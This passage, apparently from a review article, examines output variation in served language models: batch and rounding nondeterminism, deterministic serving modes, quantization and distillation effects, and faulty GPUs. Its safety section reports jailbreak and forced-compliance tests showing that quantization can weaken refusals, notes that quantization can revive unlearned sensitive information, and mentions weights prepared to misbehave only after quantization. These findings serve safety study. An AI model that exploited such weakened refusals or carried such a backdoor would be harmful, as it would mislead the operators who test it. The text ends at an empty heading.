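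Outsiders can observe variation in closed models but can't hold the server's settings fixed to find its cause. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b. Batch size could explain this, but so could an unannounced change to OpenAI's hardware or software. At temperature 0.7, almost every run of both models gave a new text.

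### Sampled answers

Most people use models at temperatures above zero, so it is more useful to know whether rounding changes what a model tends to answer. Yuan and colleagues also tested sampling at temperature 0.7, using six combinations of batch size and GPU count. With 64 attempts at each AIME'24 problem, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average scores ranged from 54.2% to 55.2% in BF16 and from 53.4% to 55.6% in FP32. The researchers attribute the wider spread in FP32, the more precise format, to the small number of problems.

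Sampling error is enough to explain both ranges. Each average covers 1,920 answers (64 attempts at each of 30 problems), so chance alone could give it a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points. The measured standard deviations were 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32. On MATH500, scores varied more in BF16 than in FP32, with standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.10 points, but sampling error there could reach about 0.65 points.

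FP32 probably looks steadier on MATH500 because it repeats the same random draws. Servers generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored exactly 11.25% on AIME'24 in all six FP32 configurations, which would be very unlikely if the draws had been new each time. In BF16, rounding sometimes moves a probability enough for the same random number to select a different token, which changes the rest of the answer.

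Yuan and colleagues conclude that researchers who sample in BF16 may need many more runs to reach the same statistical confidence. This is true for someone who wants to reproduce a published score exactly, but these results give little reason to think that rounding adds to the sampling error in an estimate of how often the model is right.

*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports a similar result from changing only the GPU. An earlier study had run a model with 1.7 billion weights on an RTX 5090, and the researchers reran it on an RTX PRO 6000 with identical requests and the same batch-invariant server. The tokens differed in about 58% of calls, and in about 67% of the calls in two groups of runs with fixed seeds, but accuracy differed by at most one percentage point in every setup. Of 54 confidence intervals for the difference in accuracy, two excluded zero, and chance would produce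 two or three if these were 95% intervals. The researchers rechecked nine of the first study's conclusions, and none changed. The two GPUs share an architecture, though, so the result may not apply to a move from an Nvidia GPU to a TPU.

Changing the whole serving program can have a more lasting effect. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared six serving programs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The gap between the best and worst average accuracy was nearly the same at temperature 0.7 as with greedy decoding, and it persisted on a second type of GPU. Each program has its own kernels and often its own default settings, so this comparison can't show that rounding caused the gap. It does show that sampling won't necessarily hide a difference in software.

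None of these experiments measured harmful answers, and they would have had trouble detecting a change in how often rare ones occur. One part of the two-GPU comparison had 36,080 calls. In that many calls, an answer that occurs once in 10,000 would appear about 3.6 times on one GPU, and about 7.2 times on the other if it were twice as common there. Chance could easily produce a difference that large.

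### Servers with a deterministic mode

Soon after Thinking Machines published its kernels, the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, used them to build a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes tests on Qwen3-8B with 50 trials each. The simplest test repeated one prompt in batches of different sizes, and the normal mode gave three or four distinct outputs, depending on the attention kernel. A harder test randomly batched prompts of different lengths taken from the same long text, and the normal mode gave 18 distinct outputs for one of them. The deterministic mode gave one distinct output per prompt in every test.

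A year later, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, applied a stricter test to SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program with a batch-invariant mode. They compared every bit of the logits instead of the final text. They varied the batch and three other things that a busy server may change without telling the user: whether it reads a long prompt in one piece or several, whether it generates a passage token by token or reads it as part of a prompt, and whether it reuses stored results from an earlier request. They ran 784 comparisons for each model on one H200 GPU.

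| Serving program, mode and attention kernel | Llama3.1-8B: matches out of 784 | Gemma3-4B: matches out of 784 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

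Both special modes work well on Llama, except in SGLang with the Triton attention kernel. Neither works fully on Gemma, partly because Gemma limits some of its attention to recent text. Whether FlashAttention 3 applies that limit depends on the longest context in the batch, and this also affects how it divides up the sums. Another user's long conversation can therefore still change the rounding in a short one.

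Most of these mismatches would not change the text, because a difference in the last bits of the logits matters only when candidate tokens are nearly tied. But the results show that neither a mode's name nor a clean result on another model guarantees exact repeats. Vosti fixes its choice of kernels before it starts serving, and the researchers supply a machine-checked proof that other requests can't affect the result. Vosti runs on only one GPU and does not yet support mixture-of-experts models. Qin and colleagues point out that a server that always returned zeros would also be deterministic, so the proof establishes that outputs are repeatable but not that they are correct.

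*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a small test at temperature 1.0 in which the researchers sent the same requests again with the same seed. Their own server reproduced all 34 calls exactly, while a model hosted by another company reproduced none of four. They could not rule out that the host had ignored the seed, so the failure is not evidence of rounding differences, but it does mean that a customer can't rely on a seed to repeat an answer.

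### The cost of removing the variation

Kernels that always add in the same order can't adapt to the amount of work, so they run more slowly. Thinking Machines timed 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention kernel reduced that to 42. SGLang's deterministic mode took about 34% longer on average than its normal mode with its two faster attention kernels.

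In 2026, Zhao and colleagues measured larger slowdowns on large models. In their tests of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Tencent's Hy3, vLLM's batch-invariant mode reduced the number of tokens produced per second by up to 74%. For comparison, an increase from 26 to 42 seconds for the same output is a 38% reduction in tokens per second. In one test with 300 requests whose lengths came from real traffic, Qwen3-235B took 37 seconds to finish generating in the standard mode and 124 seconds in the batch-invariant mode.

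Deterministic modes can also slow down requests that don't need exact repeats. Gond and colleagues ran a batch of 11 requests, only one of which required a deterministic answer. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and total speed fell by 56%. They suggest this may be why operators mostly keep deterministic modes for debugging and verification. LMSYS recommends the same uses for SGLang's deterministic mode.

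Newer designs recover much of the speed. The system by Zhao and colleagues pads every batch to one size and produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It suits busy servers, because with a single active request nearly all the padding is wasted work. Vosti generated tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode but was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

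Yuan and colleagues propose making the rounding errors smaller instead of fixing the order of addition. Running a model entirely in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before the server uses them. It does all calculations in FP32 but needs 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 13 AIME'24 problems in each of the six A100 configurations.

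Unlike batch-invariant kernels, higher precision also makes answers more alike when the number of chips changes. In the FP32 runs, it made them more alike across GPU types too. But a few differences remain. With LayerCast, for example, the MATH500 score was 86.8% on two GPUs and 86.6% on four.

### The objection to deterministic inference

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi and colleagues argue that a single fixed answer per prompt hides a model's uncertainty, its alternative lines of reasoning, and its rare dangerous answers. They accept deterministic modes for debugging and for checking that an update hasn't broken anything, but oppose them as the default for running or evaluating a model.

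In their main experiment, the researchers tested 17 models on four standard language tasks in original and reworded versions. In the "deterministic" condition, each model gave one answer with greedy decoding. In the "stochastic" condition, it gave ten answers at temperature 0.7, and the researchers took the most common one. They divided accuracy on the reworded versions by accuracy on the originals. For Claude, this ratio was 0.79 to 0.82 with the greedy answer and 0.85 to 0.91 with ten samples.

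This is evidence against judging a model by one greedy answer, but it has little to do with reproducibility. The experiment did not compare ordinary kernels with batch-invariant ones. It also changed the temperature and the number of answers at the same time, and taking the majority answer from ten removes many occasional mistakes.

SGLang's deterministic mode covers sampling as well as greedy decoding, whereas Joshi and colleagues treat greedy decoding as the kind of determinism that batch-invariant kernels are meant to provide. The mode adds a random number, calculated from the request's seed, to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, so each token is picked with its softmax probability. Repeating a request with the same seed always gives the same answer, while varying the seed still gives the model's full range of answers.

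Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt 1% of the time. Whichever kernels the server uses, a single greedy answer will probably miss it, while 300 samples with different seeds have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including it at least once. On a batch-invariant server, the tester can then reproduce the dangerous answer from its seed and study it. Random rounding differences are a poor substitute for sampling, since all 1,000 greedy answers about Feynman began with the same 102 tokens.

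Joshi and colleagues also worry that determinism makes an attack reliable once someone has found it. This is a risk if a service uses greedy decoding or lets users choose the seed. If the server picks a new seed for every request, determinism doesn't change an attacker's chance of success on each attempt.

They would prefer operators to aim for stable probabilities across seeds, hardware and batches. Batch-invariant kernels keep probabilities exactly stable across batches, so the two sides share that goal. The stronger argument against using these kernels everywhere is that they are slower, and the experiments with sampled answers found no clear change in average accuracy that they would prevent.

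## Experiments on quantized and distilled copies

Quantization stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits, which changes the weights themselves, whereas batch size and chip type change how a server calculates with them. A quantized model takes less memory and usually runs faster. A model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits, so the 4-bit copy needs fewer chips.

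Suppose a group of four weights is 0.12, −0.53, 0.91 and −0.07, and the software has to store each as a whole number from −7 to 7, which fits in 4 bits. It divides the largest weight, ignoring signs, by 7 to get the scale, 0.91 / 7 = 0.13. It then divides every weight by the scale and stores the result rounded to the nearest whole number. When the model runs, the kernel multiplies the stored numbers by the scale.

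| Original weight | Divided by 0.13 | Stored number | Weight in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.13 |
| −0.53 | −4.08 | −4 | −0.52 |
| 0.91 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.91 |
| −0.07 | −0.54 | −1 | −0.13 |

Three of the weights hardly change, but the smallest nearly doubles. With 8 bits, the whole numbers run from −127 to 127, and −0.07 becomes about −0.072.

One large weight can make rounding much less accurate for the other weights that share its scale. If the third weight were 9.1 instead of 0.91, the scale would be 1.3 and the other three weights would all become zero. Software therefore gives each small group of weights its own scale. The main 4-bit format tested in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) uses groups of 64 weights, and storing the scales and offsets raises the average to 4.5 bits per weight.

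These errors are the same for every request, unlike rounding errors that depend on server load, which vary from batch to batch. A quantized copy always uses −0.13 where the original uses −0.07, so it is in effect a slightly different model and may consistently favour some answers over others.

### What an operator can quantize

An operator can quantize a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each request, as well as its weights. Labels such as W8A16 give the precision of both, in this case 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations. The operator can also separately quantize the results that a server stores for earlier tokens. This saves the most memory in long conversations, but the resulting copy may match the original on short prompts and differ from it on long ones.

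Most compressed copies come from post-training quantization, in which someone rounds the weights of a finished model. In quantization-aware training, the developer instead simulates the rounding during training, so the model learns weights that work at low precision. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, describe this method as expensive because it requires access to the training process. If a developer trained and released a model at 4 bits, a host that serves it at 4 bits has not compressed it. The fair comparison is with the version that the developer released and tested.

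### Why average scores hide the change

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, April 2025) compared five models with copies quantized to FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, on four tests: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The table gives the change in score after quantization, in percentage points.

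| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −0.4 | −3.7 | −1.4 | +1.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.5 | −3.8 | −5.2 | −2.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | −0.3 | −0.9 | 0.0 | +3.7 |
| Qwen2-72B | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.3 | +1.0 |

Most of these differences are small. Repeated runs of the original Llama-3-8B varied by about 5 points on GSM8K, and those of the original Mistral-7B by about 6, so the quantized copies' lower scores on that test could easily be due to chance. The exception is Llama-3-8B's score on MATH, which fell from 20.4% to 15.2%, while repeated runs of the original had a standard deviation of only 1.9 points. Even that result is uncertain, because the quantized copy's four runs may amount to a single run. Their standard deviation was exactly zero, which is very unlikely for fresh samples at temperature 0.5.

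*Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for five models with 3 to 14 billion weights. The largest fall in accuracy at any precision was 3.1 points, and every confidence interval overlapped its counterpart at the other precisions. But confidence intervals can overlap even when there is a small, consistent loss, and the study's two Llama models scored 1.2 to 2.4 points lower at 4 bits on all four tests. If quantization had no effect and each comparison were an independent coin toss, the chance of all eight scores falling would be 1 in 256.

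A compressed copy of a model can match the original's accuracy while getting different questions right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) counted "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right when a model is compressed. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with 1,838 questions, a 4-bit copy of Llama2-7b chat had exactly the same accuracy as the original, 77.2%, but 6.09% of the answers had flipped. That is about 112 answers, half of them flipping in each direction.

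| | Quantized copy right | Quantized copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 1,363 | 56 |
| Original wrong | 56 | 363 |

Both copies answered 1,419 questions correctly, but not the same 1,419.

The flips between right and wrong answers roughly balance, even though a wrong answer becomes right only if it changes to the single correct option. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices, which is usually wide when the model is right and narrow when it is wrong, so wrong answers change more often. For Llama2-70b chat on MMLU, a 4-bit copy changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Per 1,000 questions, about 32 right answers became wrong, 24 wrong answers became right, and another 24 wrong answers changed to a different wrong option. The score fell by only 0.8 points although 80 answers changed. Researchers had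 already found that 4-bit copies lose the most confidence where the original was unsure, and *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) uses that finding to examine whether disagreement between two copies can warn that a particular answer is wrong.

The number of bits in the weights is a poor guide to how many answers flip. On MMLU, a copy of Llama2-7b chat with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations flipped 0.6% of answers. Two copies with 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations, made by different methods, flipped 4.2% and 13.6%, while a copy with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations flipped 8.3%. The methods differ in other ways, but these figures suggest that rounding the activations can flip as many answers as halving the bits in the weights. Larger models flipped fewer answers, with Llama2-70b flipping 3% to 8% at 4 bits.

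### Telling a change from a loss

Balanced flips are evidence that a copy behaves differently, but not that it is worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) criticises the work on flips for not measuring statistical significance and proposes McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one copy gets right and the other gets wrong. If compression does no net harm, a flip should be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

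For Llama2-7b on PIQA, 56 answers went from right to wrong and 56 from wrong to right, so there is no sign of harm. For Llama2-70b on MMLU, about 451 answers went from right to wrong and 342 from wrong to right. If the 793 flips were equally likely to go either way, about 396 would go in each direction, with a standard deviation of 14, so 451 is nearly four standard deviations too many. The 0.78-point fall in the score is therefore small but almost certainly real. Comparing the two scores as if they were independent would have missed it, because that ignores the fact that both copies answered the same 14,042 questions and gives the difference a standard error of about 0.58 points.

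Flips are also a coarse measure because they miss any change that leaves the top answer the same. In the earlier example, Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne have logits of 3, 2 and 0. If quantization lowers Canberra's logit by 0.5, greedy decoding still chooses Canberra. At temperature 1, however, the probability of Canberra, the correct answer, falls from 70.5% to 59.2%.

KL divergence picks this up. It compares the original probabilities p with the quantized copy's probabilities q using the formula

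KL = Σ p(i) × ln(p(i) / q(i)),

which is zero when the two sets are identical and about 0.028 here. On MMLU, Dutta and colleagues found that copies with a higher KL divergence nearly always had more flips. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) also argues for comparing whole distributions, though it warns that KL divergence reacts strongly to probabilities near zero, which are common in heavily compressed models.

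Perplexity, another standard measure, has the same weakness as accuracy. It reflects the average probability a model gives to the words of a real text, and a lower value is better. When Dutta and colleagues added random noise to the logarithms of these probabilities, perplexity stayed at 5.70 because the gains and losses cancelled, but the share of tokens the model would have picked correctly fell from 61.3% to 21.5%.

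Rababah and colleagues later measured how often an original and a quantized copy both answer correctly, for four models at 2 to 8 bits. The highest share was 68.2%, from which they report a flip rate of 31.8%, but that rate includes questions that both copies got wrong. They report accuracy in that case as 80.8% for the original and 71.0% for the copy, so 12.6% of answers changed from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right, a total of 15.4%.

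Their comparisons with the originals also look unreliable. Llama-3.1-8B's score on ARC, a science test, fell from 81.1% in the original to 64.2% at 8 bits, but then stayed between 64% and 65% down to 3 bits. A large drop at the mildest compression, followed by almost none, suggests that the originals ran under different test conditions. The comparisons among the quantized copies are more useful. They show little loss of accuracy down to about 4 bits and a clear loss at 2 bits for some models. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 62.8% on ARC at 8 bits to 54.2% at 2 bits.

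### Long answers

Answers that need several steps of reasoning flip more often than short ones. On GSM8K, where a model writes out its working, an 8-bit copy of Cohere's R+ model scored 69.5%, the same as the original, but 12.4% of its answers had flipped, about 82 from right to wrong and as many from wrong to right. The 4-bit copy scored 50.3%, a drop that an accuracy test would catch. On TriviaQA, which asks for short facts, 8-bit and 4-bit copies of Llama2-70b flipped only 2% to 5% of answers.

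Quantization may not explain all the flips on GSM8K, since Yuan and colleagues found that changing only the batch size or the number of GPUs also flipped some answers. A fair test would compare the number of answers that flip after quantization with the number that flip between two runs of the original model under different loads. Dutta and colleagues don't report such a baseline for GSM8K.

They also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 graded out of ten. Llama2-70b scored 7.43 at 16 bits, 7.06 at 8 bits and 7.02 at 4 bits with one method. A different 4-bit method lowered its score on the second part from 7.35 to 6.39. The researchers also read the answers themselves and found that the 4-bit copy rambled more and ignored instructions more often. Asked to list only books published after 1980, for example, it included some from 1954. They picked their ten published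 examples from about 30 with similar problems and call this part of the work subjective. Results for the smaller models were more mixed. The 4-bit copy of Llama2-13b made with the first method scored 6.81, higher than the original's 6.52.

### Refusals and safety tests

Whether a model refuses a harmful request often depends on the first few tokens of its reply, so a small error in the weights could affect refusals more than answers to exam questions. Kaya tested this on three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights, using greedy decoding, and included 8-bit copies to measure how many replies change for no important reason.

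When the experimenter forced replies to begin with eight tokens of a compliant answer, only 7% to 35% of the 8-bit copies' replies matched the original's word for word. A judge model gave the copy's reply a different verdict from the original's on 3% to 10% of the prompts. Yet the overall rate of harmful replies changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points, and chance could explain all three changes in that rate. A single prompt that the original refuses and a compressed copy answers is therefore weak evidence that compression has damaged the model.

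The next table shows the change at 4 bits in the percentage of replies that did what the prompt asked. In the first test, Kaya made replies to 562 harmful requests begin with the compliant opening. In the second, the models replied freely to 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a request so that it gets past a model's safety training.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
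| Forced opening | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free reply to jailbreaks | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. With human labels, the +6.2 became +19.4, with a wide interval from 6 to 33. The estimate was higher partly because the judge tended to miss harmful replies that the length limit had cut short. The −10.3 came from the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B, which stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13. This copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so the change isn't clearly an improvement in safety.

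Kaya then tested whether any error of the same size would have these effects. Shuffled or random errors as large as the real ones moved the models by several points in either direction, but the shifts averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed the shift. Halving the error still lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by 5.8 points, although it hardly changed how well the model predicted ordinary text. This is good evidence that the particular pattern of rounding matters, and that two hosts' 4-bit copies of the same model can refuse at different rates.

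*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the largest effects. Kadadekar tested compressed copies of six models with up to 7 billion weights. Eleven of the copies used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods that use sample text to guide the rounding. In seven of these eleven, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. A standard quality score nevertheless rose by 3 to 8 points in three of the seven and fell by less than 1.5 points, if at all, in the other four.

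| Model | Method | Change in refusals, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −12.3 |

A model judged these replies too. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 items and agreed with the first on about 90% of them. All seven results held.

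The two studies' results for Llama-3.2-3B seem to conflict. Kadadekar found that an AWQ copy refused much less, while Kaya found that a plain 4-bit copy refused more and that an AWQ copy did not reproduce this change. The studies used different prompts, software and judges, any of which could explain the difference. Their results are more consistent for Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format from the program llama.cpp. Kaya found no shift with it in either of the two models that had shifted in other formats, and in Kadadekar's tests it never changed the judged refusal rate by more than 2.7 points. Neither study tested a model of the size that large hosted services run. Large models flip fewer exam answers, so their refusals may also be steadier, but this is untested.

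Quantization can also undo deliberate training. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a finding that, after quantization, models could recover up to 83% of the sensitive information that developers had trained them to forget. The four-weight example suggests a likely reason. If the extra training moved the first weight from 0.12 to 0.15, both values would round to 0.13, and the change would vanish. Someone can also prepare a model's weights so that it behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after quantization.

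### Published files that did not work

Some quantized files fail outright. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. It gave each file 15 easy programming tasks, then gave a full set of 164 to those that failed nearly all of them. Seven files, or 2.3%, did not work. Six solved none of the 164 tasks and the seventh solved 6.

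All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of small models: four of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, one of Phi-3.5-mini and two of Llama-3.2-1B. They made up about 15% of the library's 48 files in that range of sizes and formats. The broken files still produced text at normal speed. One 3-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B replied to a simple task with a fluent introduction, the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, but no working code.

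In the first version of the study, Patodiya called the files defective after comparing them with another distributor's files, which were made with a different recipe. Patodiya withdrew that diagnosis after rebuilding five of the files from the original weights. The rebuilt files contained exactly the same stored weights as the published ones and differed only in one format setting that had changed in newer software. So the published files were not corrupted, and the recipe produced useless files even when it was applied correctly.

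The recipe did not include calibration. A calibrating program runs sample text through the model to find which weights usually multiply large numbers, then chooses scales that keep the errors on those weights small. In the four-weight example, a scale of 0.11 would turn −0.07 into −0.11 instead of −0.13, but it would also reduce 0.91 to 0.77, the largest value available. This scale is better if the −0.07 weight usually multiplies large numbers and the 0.91 weight usually multiplies numbers close to zero.

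| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B file | Solved without calibration, of 164 | Solved with Patodiya's calibration |
|---|---|---|
| q2_K | 0 | 106 to 113 |
| q3_K_M | 0 | 76 to 89 |
| q3_K_L | 0 | 80 to 86 |

Copies in a fourth format, q3_K_S, solved at most 30 tasks under any calibration, compared with 132 for the library's 4-bit file. Calibration also helped Phi-3.5-mini, though its best 2-bit copy solved only 37 tasks. The failures of the two Llama files remain unexplained, because Patodiya did not rebuild them and another distributor's calibrated versions also failed.

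Missing calibration doesn't fully explain the failure either, because the same recipe without calibration left the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B working at all four low-bit levels. Nobody could have predicted the failure from the recipe alone. A test that takes about 30 seconds per file would have caught it, yet the five files that Patodiya rebuilt were still in the library, unchanged, in October 2026.

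Two other files seemed broken only because they lacked a prompt template. Volunteers had published these versions of deepseek-coder-6.7B without one, so Ollama used a generic template. The same weights solved 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks with the generic template, and 98 and 101 with the one the model was trained on.

The study tested only downloads for personal computers, and only on programming, so the 2.3% figure doesn't estimate how often hosted services fail. It does establish that checking a file against its recipe can't replace running it.

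### Distilled models

Distillation goes further than quantization because it produces a new model. A developer has a large model, the teacher, answer many prompts, then trains a smaller model, the student, to produce the same answers. If the developer has the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn from those too. In the capital-city example, it would learn to give Canberra 70.5% and Sydney 25.9%, instead of learning only from the one word sampled from the teacher.

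Each weight in a quantized copy is a rounded version of one weight in the original. A distilled copy, or student, usually has fewer weights than the original model, its teacher, and often a different design, so its weights don't correspond to the teacher's. The student imitates the teacher on prompts like those in its training data, but distillation doesn't limit how far it can depart from the teacher on other prompts. Running the student at higher precision would not make it behave more like the teacher.

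DeepSeek's R1 is an example of how a teacher model and its students can end up under one name. In January 2025, the company released this reasoning model, which has 671 billion weights, along with six students that have 1.5 to 70 billion. The students are Qwen and Llama models, originally from Alibaba and Meta, that DeepSeek trained further on answers written by R1. DeepSeek includes the teacher, the method, the original model and the size in each student's name, as in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model whose scores varied most in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues.

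In 2025 Ollama's library shortened the names, listing the distilled models and the full model together as sizes of "deepseek-r1". A user who chose the 7-billion-parameter version therefore got a Qwen model with about 1% as many weights as R1. If the user gets worse answers than those in reports about R1, that is no reason to suspect the server, because the copy may be running its own weights correctly.

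## Measurements of faulty chips

A quantized or distilled model behaves in much the same way on every healthy chip. A faulty chip affects only the served copy that runs on it, while other copies with the same weights and software keep working correctly. (A bug in a kernel or compiler, by contrast, affects every chip of a type alike.)

Some faulty chips crash or report an error, and the operator replaces them. Others return a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. This can happen because chips check their memory more thoroughly than their arithmetic. Memory usually stores each value with a few extra bits, called an error-correcting code, that reveal whether a bit has changed. But if a circuit multiplies 3 by 3 and gets 8, the memory stores 8 with a valid code, so no later check finds anything wrong.

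*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 GPUs with confirmed faults from ByteDance's training clusters. Tests before deployment found 25% of the faults. Another 25% appeared in the first two months, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. The vendor's analysis suggested that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Memory-error counts, clock speeds and temperature readings did not distinguish the faulty GPUs from healthy ones.

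### Why a fault stays with one machine

Wear and manufacturing defects damage particular circuits, so only operations that use those circuits go wrong. Zheng and colleagues tested matrix multiplication on four of the faulty GPUs, using the general-purpose cores and the tensor cores in several number formats.

| GPU | General cores, FP32 | General cores, FP64 | Tensor cores, BF16 and FP16 | Tensor cores, TF32 | Tensor cores, INT8 |
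|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | correct | wrong | correct | correct | correct |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong | wrong |

A copy that multiplies in BF16 could therefore get correct products on all four GPUs, while a quantized copy that multiplies 8-bit whole numbers (INT8) would get wrong products on GPUs 2 and 4.

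However, faulty chips can produce errors in BF16 too. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced BF16 errors on another GPU to a single execution unit, one of the many blocks of circuits that work in parallel. The unit's matrix circuits gave wrong results, but its ordinary arithmetic circuits handled the same inputs correctly. The wrong numbers formed a regular pattern in the output, mostly in runs of four.

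Faults also depend on the numbers being multiplied. When Lei and colleagues scaled the inputs on one faulty GPU, errors appeared only in certain ranges. Meta (2025) adds that faults depend on voltage, clock frequency, temperature and age, so a chip may fail only when it is hot or busy.

These conditions make many faults intermittent. ByteDance's engineers started ten training runs from the same saved weights on one cluster. In six of them, a faulty GPU made the training loss, a measure of the model's error, jump at different steps. Another GPU passed every offline test after a reboot, then failed again a month later.

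A faulty chip can also make errors consistently. Slashdot's *How Reliable Are Modern CPUs?* quotes Google's Peter Hochschild on a processor core that encrypted data wrongly, so that only the same core could decrypt it. Repeating a computation on the same chip can therefore miss a fault that a comparison with another chip would reveal.

### How many chips are faulty

The early fleet studies covered ordinary processors (CPUs). Google's *Cores that don't count* (2021) reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines, according to Slashdot. Meta's *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) drew on hundreds of thousands of machines. VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors* gives Meta's rate as one in a thousand devices and describes a database calculation that wrongly returned 0, which led to missing rows. Alibaba's 2023 study of its production CPUs produced a system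 called Farron, which combines prioritised testing with temperature control, according to Lei and colleagues.

The next table gives newer figures, mostly for AI chips. The Llama and Gemini figures come from the companies' own reports, as cited in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025).

| Fleet | Size or period | Silent data corruption |
|---|---|---|
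| Meta's devices, 2025 | Not stated | About one fault per 1,000 devices |
| Meta's Llama 3 training | Up to 16,000 GPUs, 54 days | 6 interruptions |
| Google's Gemini training | Not stated | An event every week or two |
| ByteDance's training, 2026 | 35 million GPU-hours | 18 incidents on 13 GPUs |

ByteDance had one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. If all 16,000 of Meta's GPUs ran throughout the 54 days, Meta had one interruption per 3.5 million. But Meta counted only corruption that stopped the job. Only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure, so Meta may have had many more incidents than it counted.

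*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent data corruption among the new failure modes that Meta had to resolve when it added AMD's MI350X GPUs to its training fleet.

A copy of a large model runs on many chips, so it is more likely to include a faulty chip than any single chip is to be faulty. If one chip in 1,000 is faulty and a copy uses 32 chips, the chance that it includes at least one faulty chip is 1 − 0.999^32, or about 3%. Testing lowers this figure by removing some faulty chips, but it misses many. Vendor diagnostics caught two of the eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues tested. All eight had passed strict tests before entering service, so this result measures how many faulty machines a repeat test catches after earlier tests missed them, not the share that testing catches overall. Meta (2022) reported that, for its CPUs, tests run alongside live work found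 70% of corruptions within 15 days, while the other 30% needed separate, slower testing.

How often a faulty chip makes errors matters as much as how many chips are faulty. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports that AI chips already known to be defective gave a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking during training. That is one wrong output every 1,092 hours, or about 45 days. A copy that answered one request per second would give 3.9 million answers in that time.

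Other chips are far from this median. Some of ByteDance's faulty GPUs failed every time engineers replayed the workload that had exposed them, while others failed as rarely as once in 100 million replays. A chip that fails constantly would ruin enough answers for an operator to notice, but one that fails every few weeks would be almost impossible to find from its answers alone.

### Telling a fault from rounding

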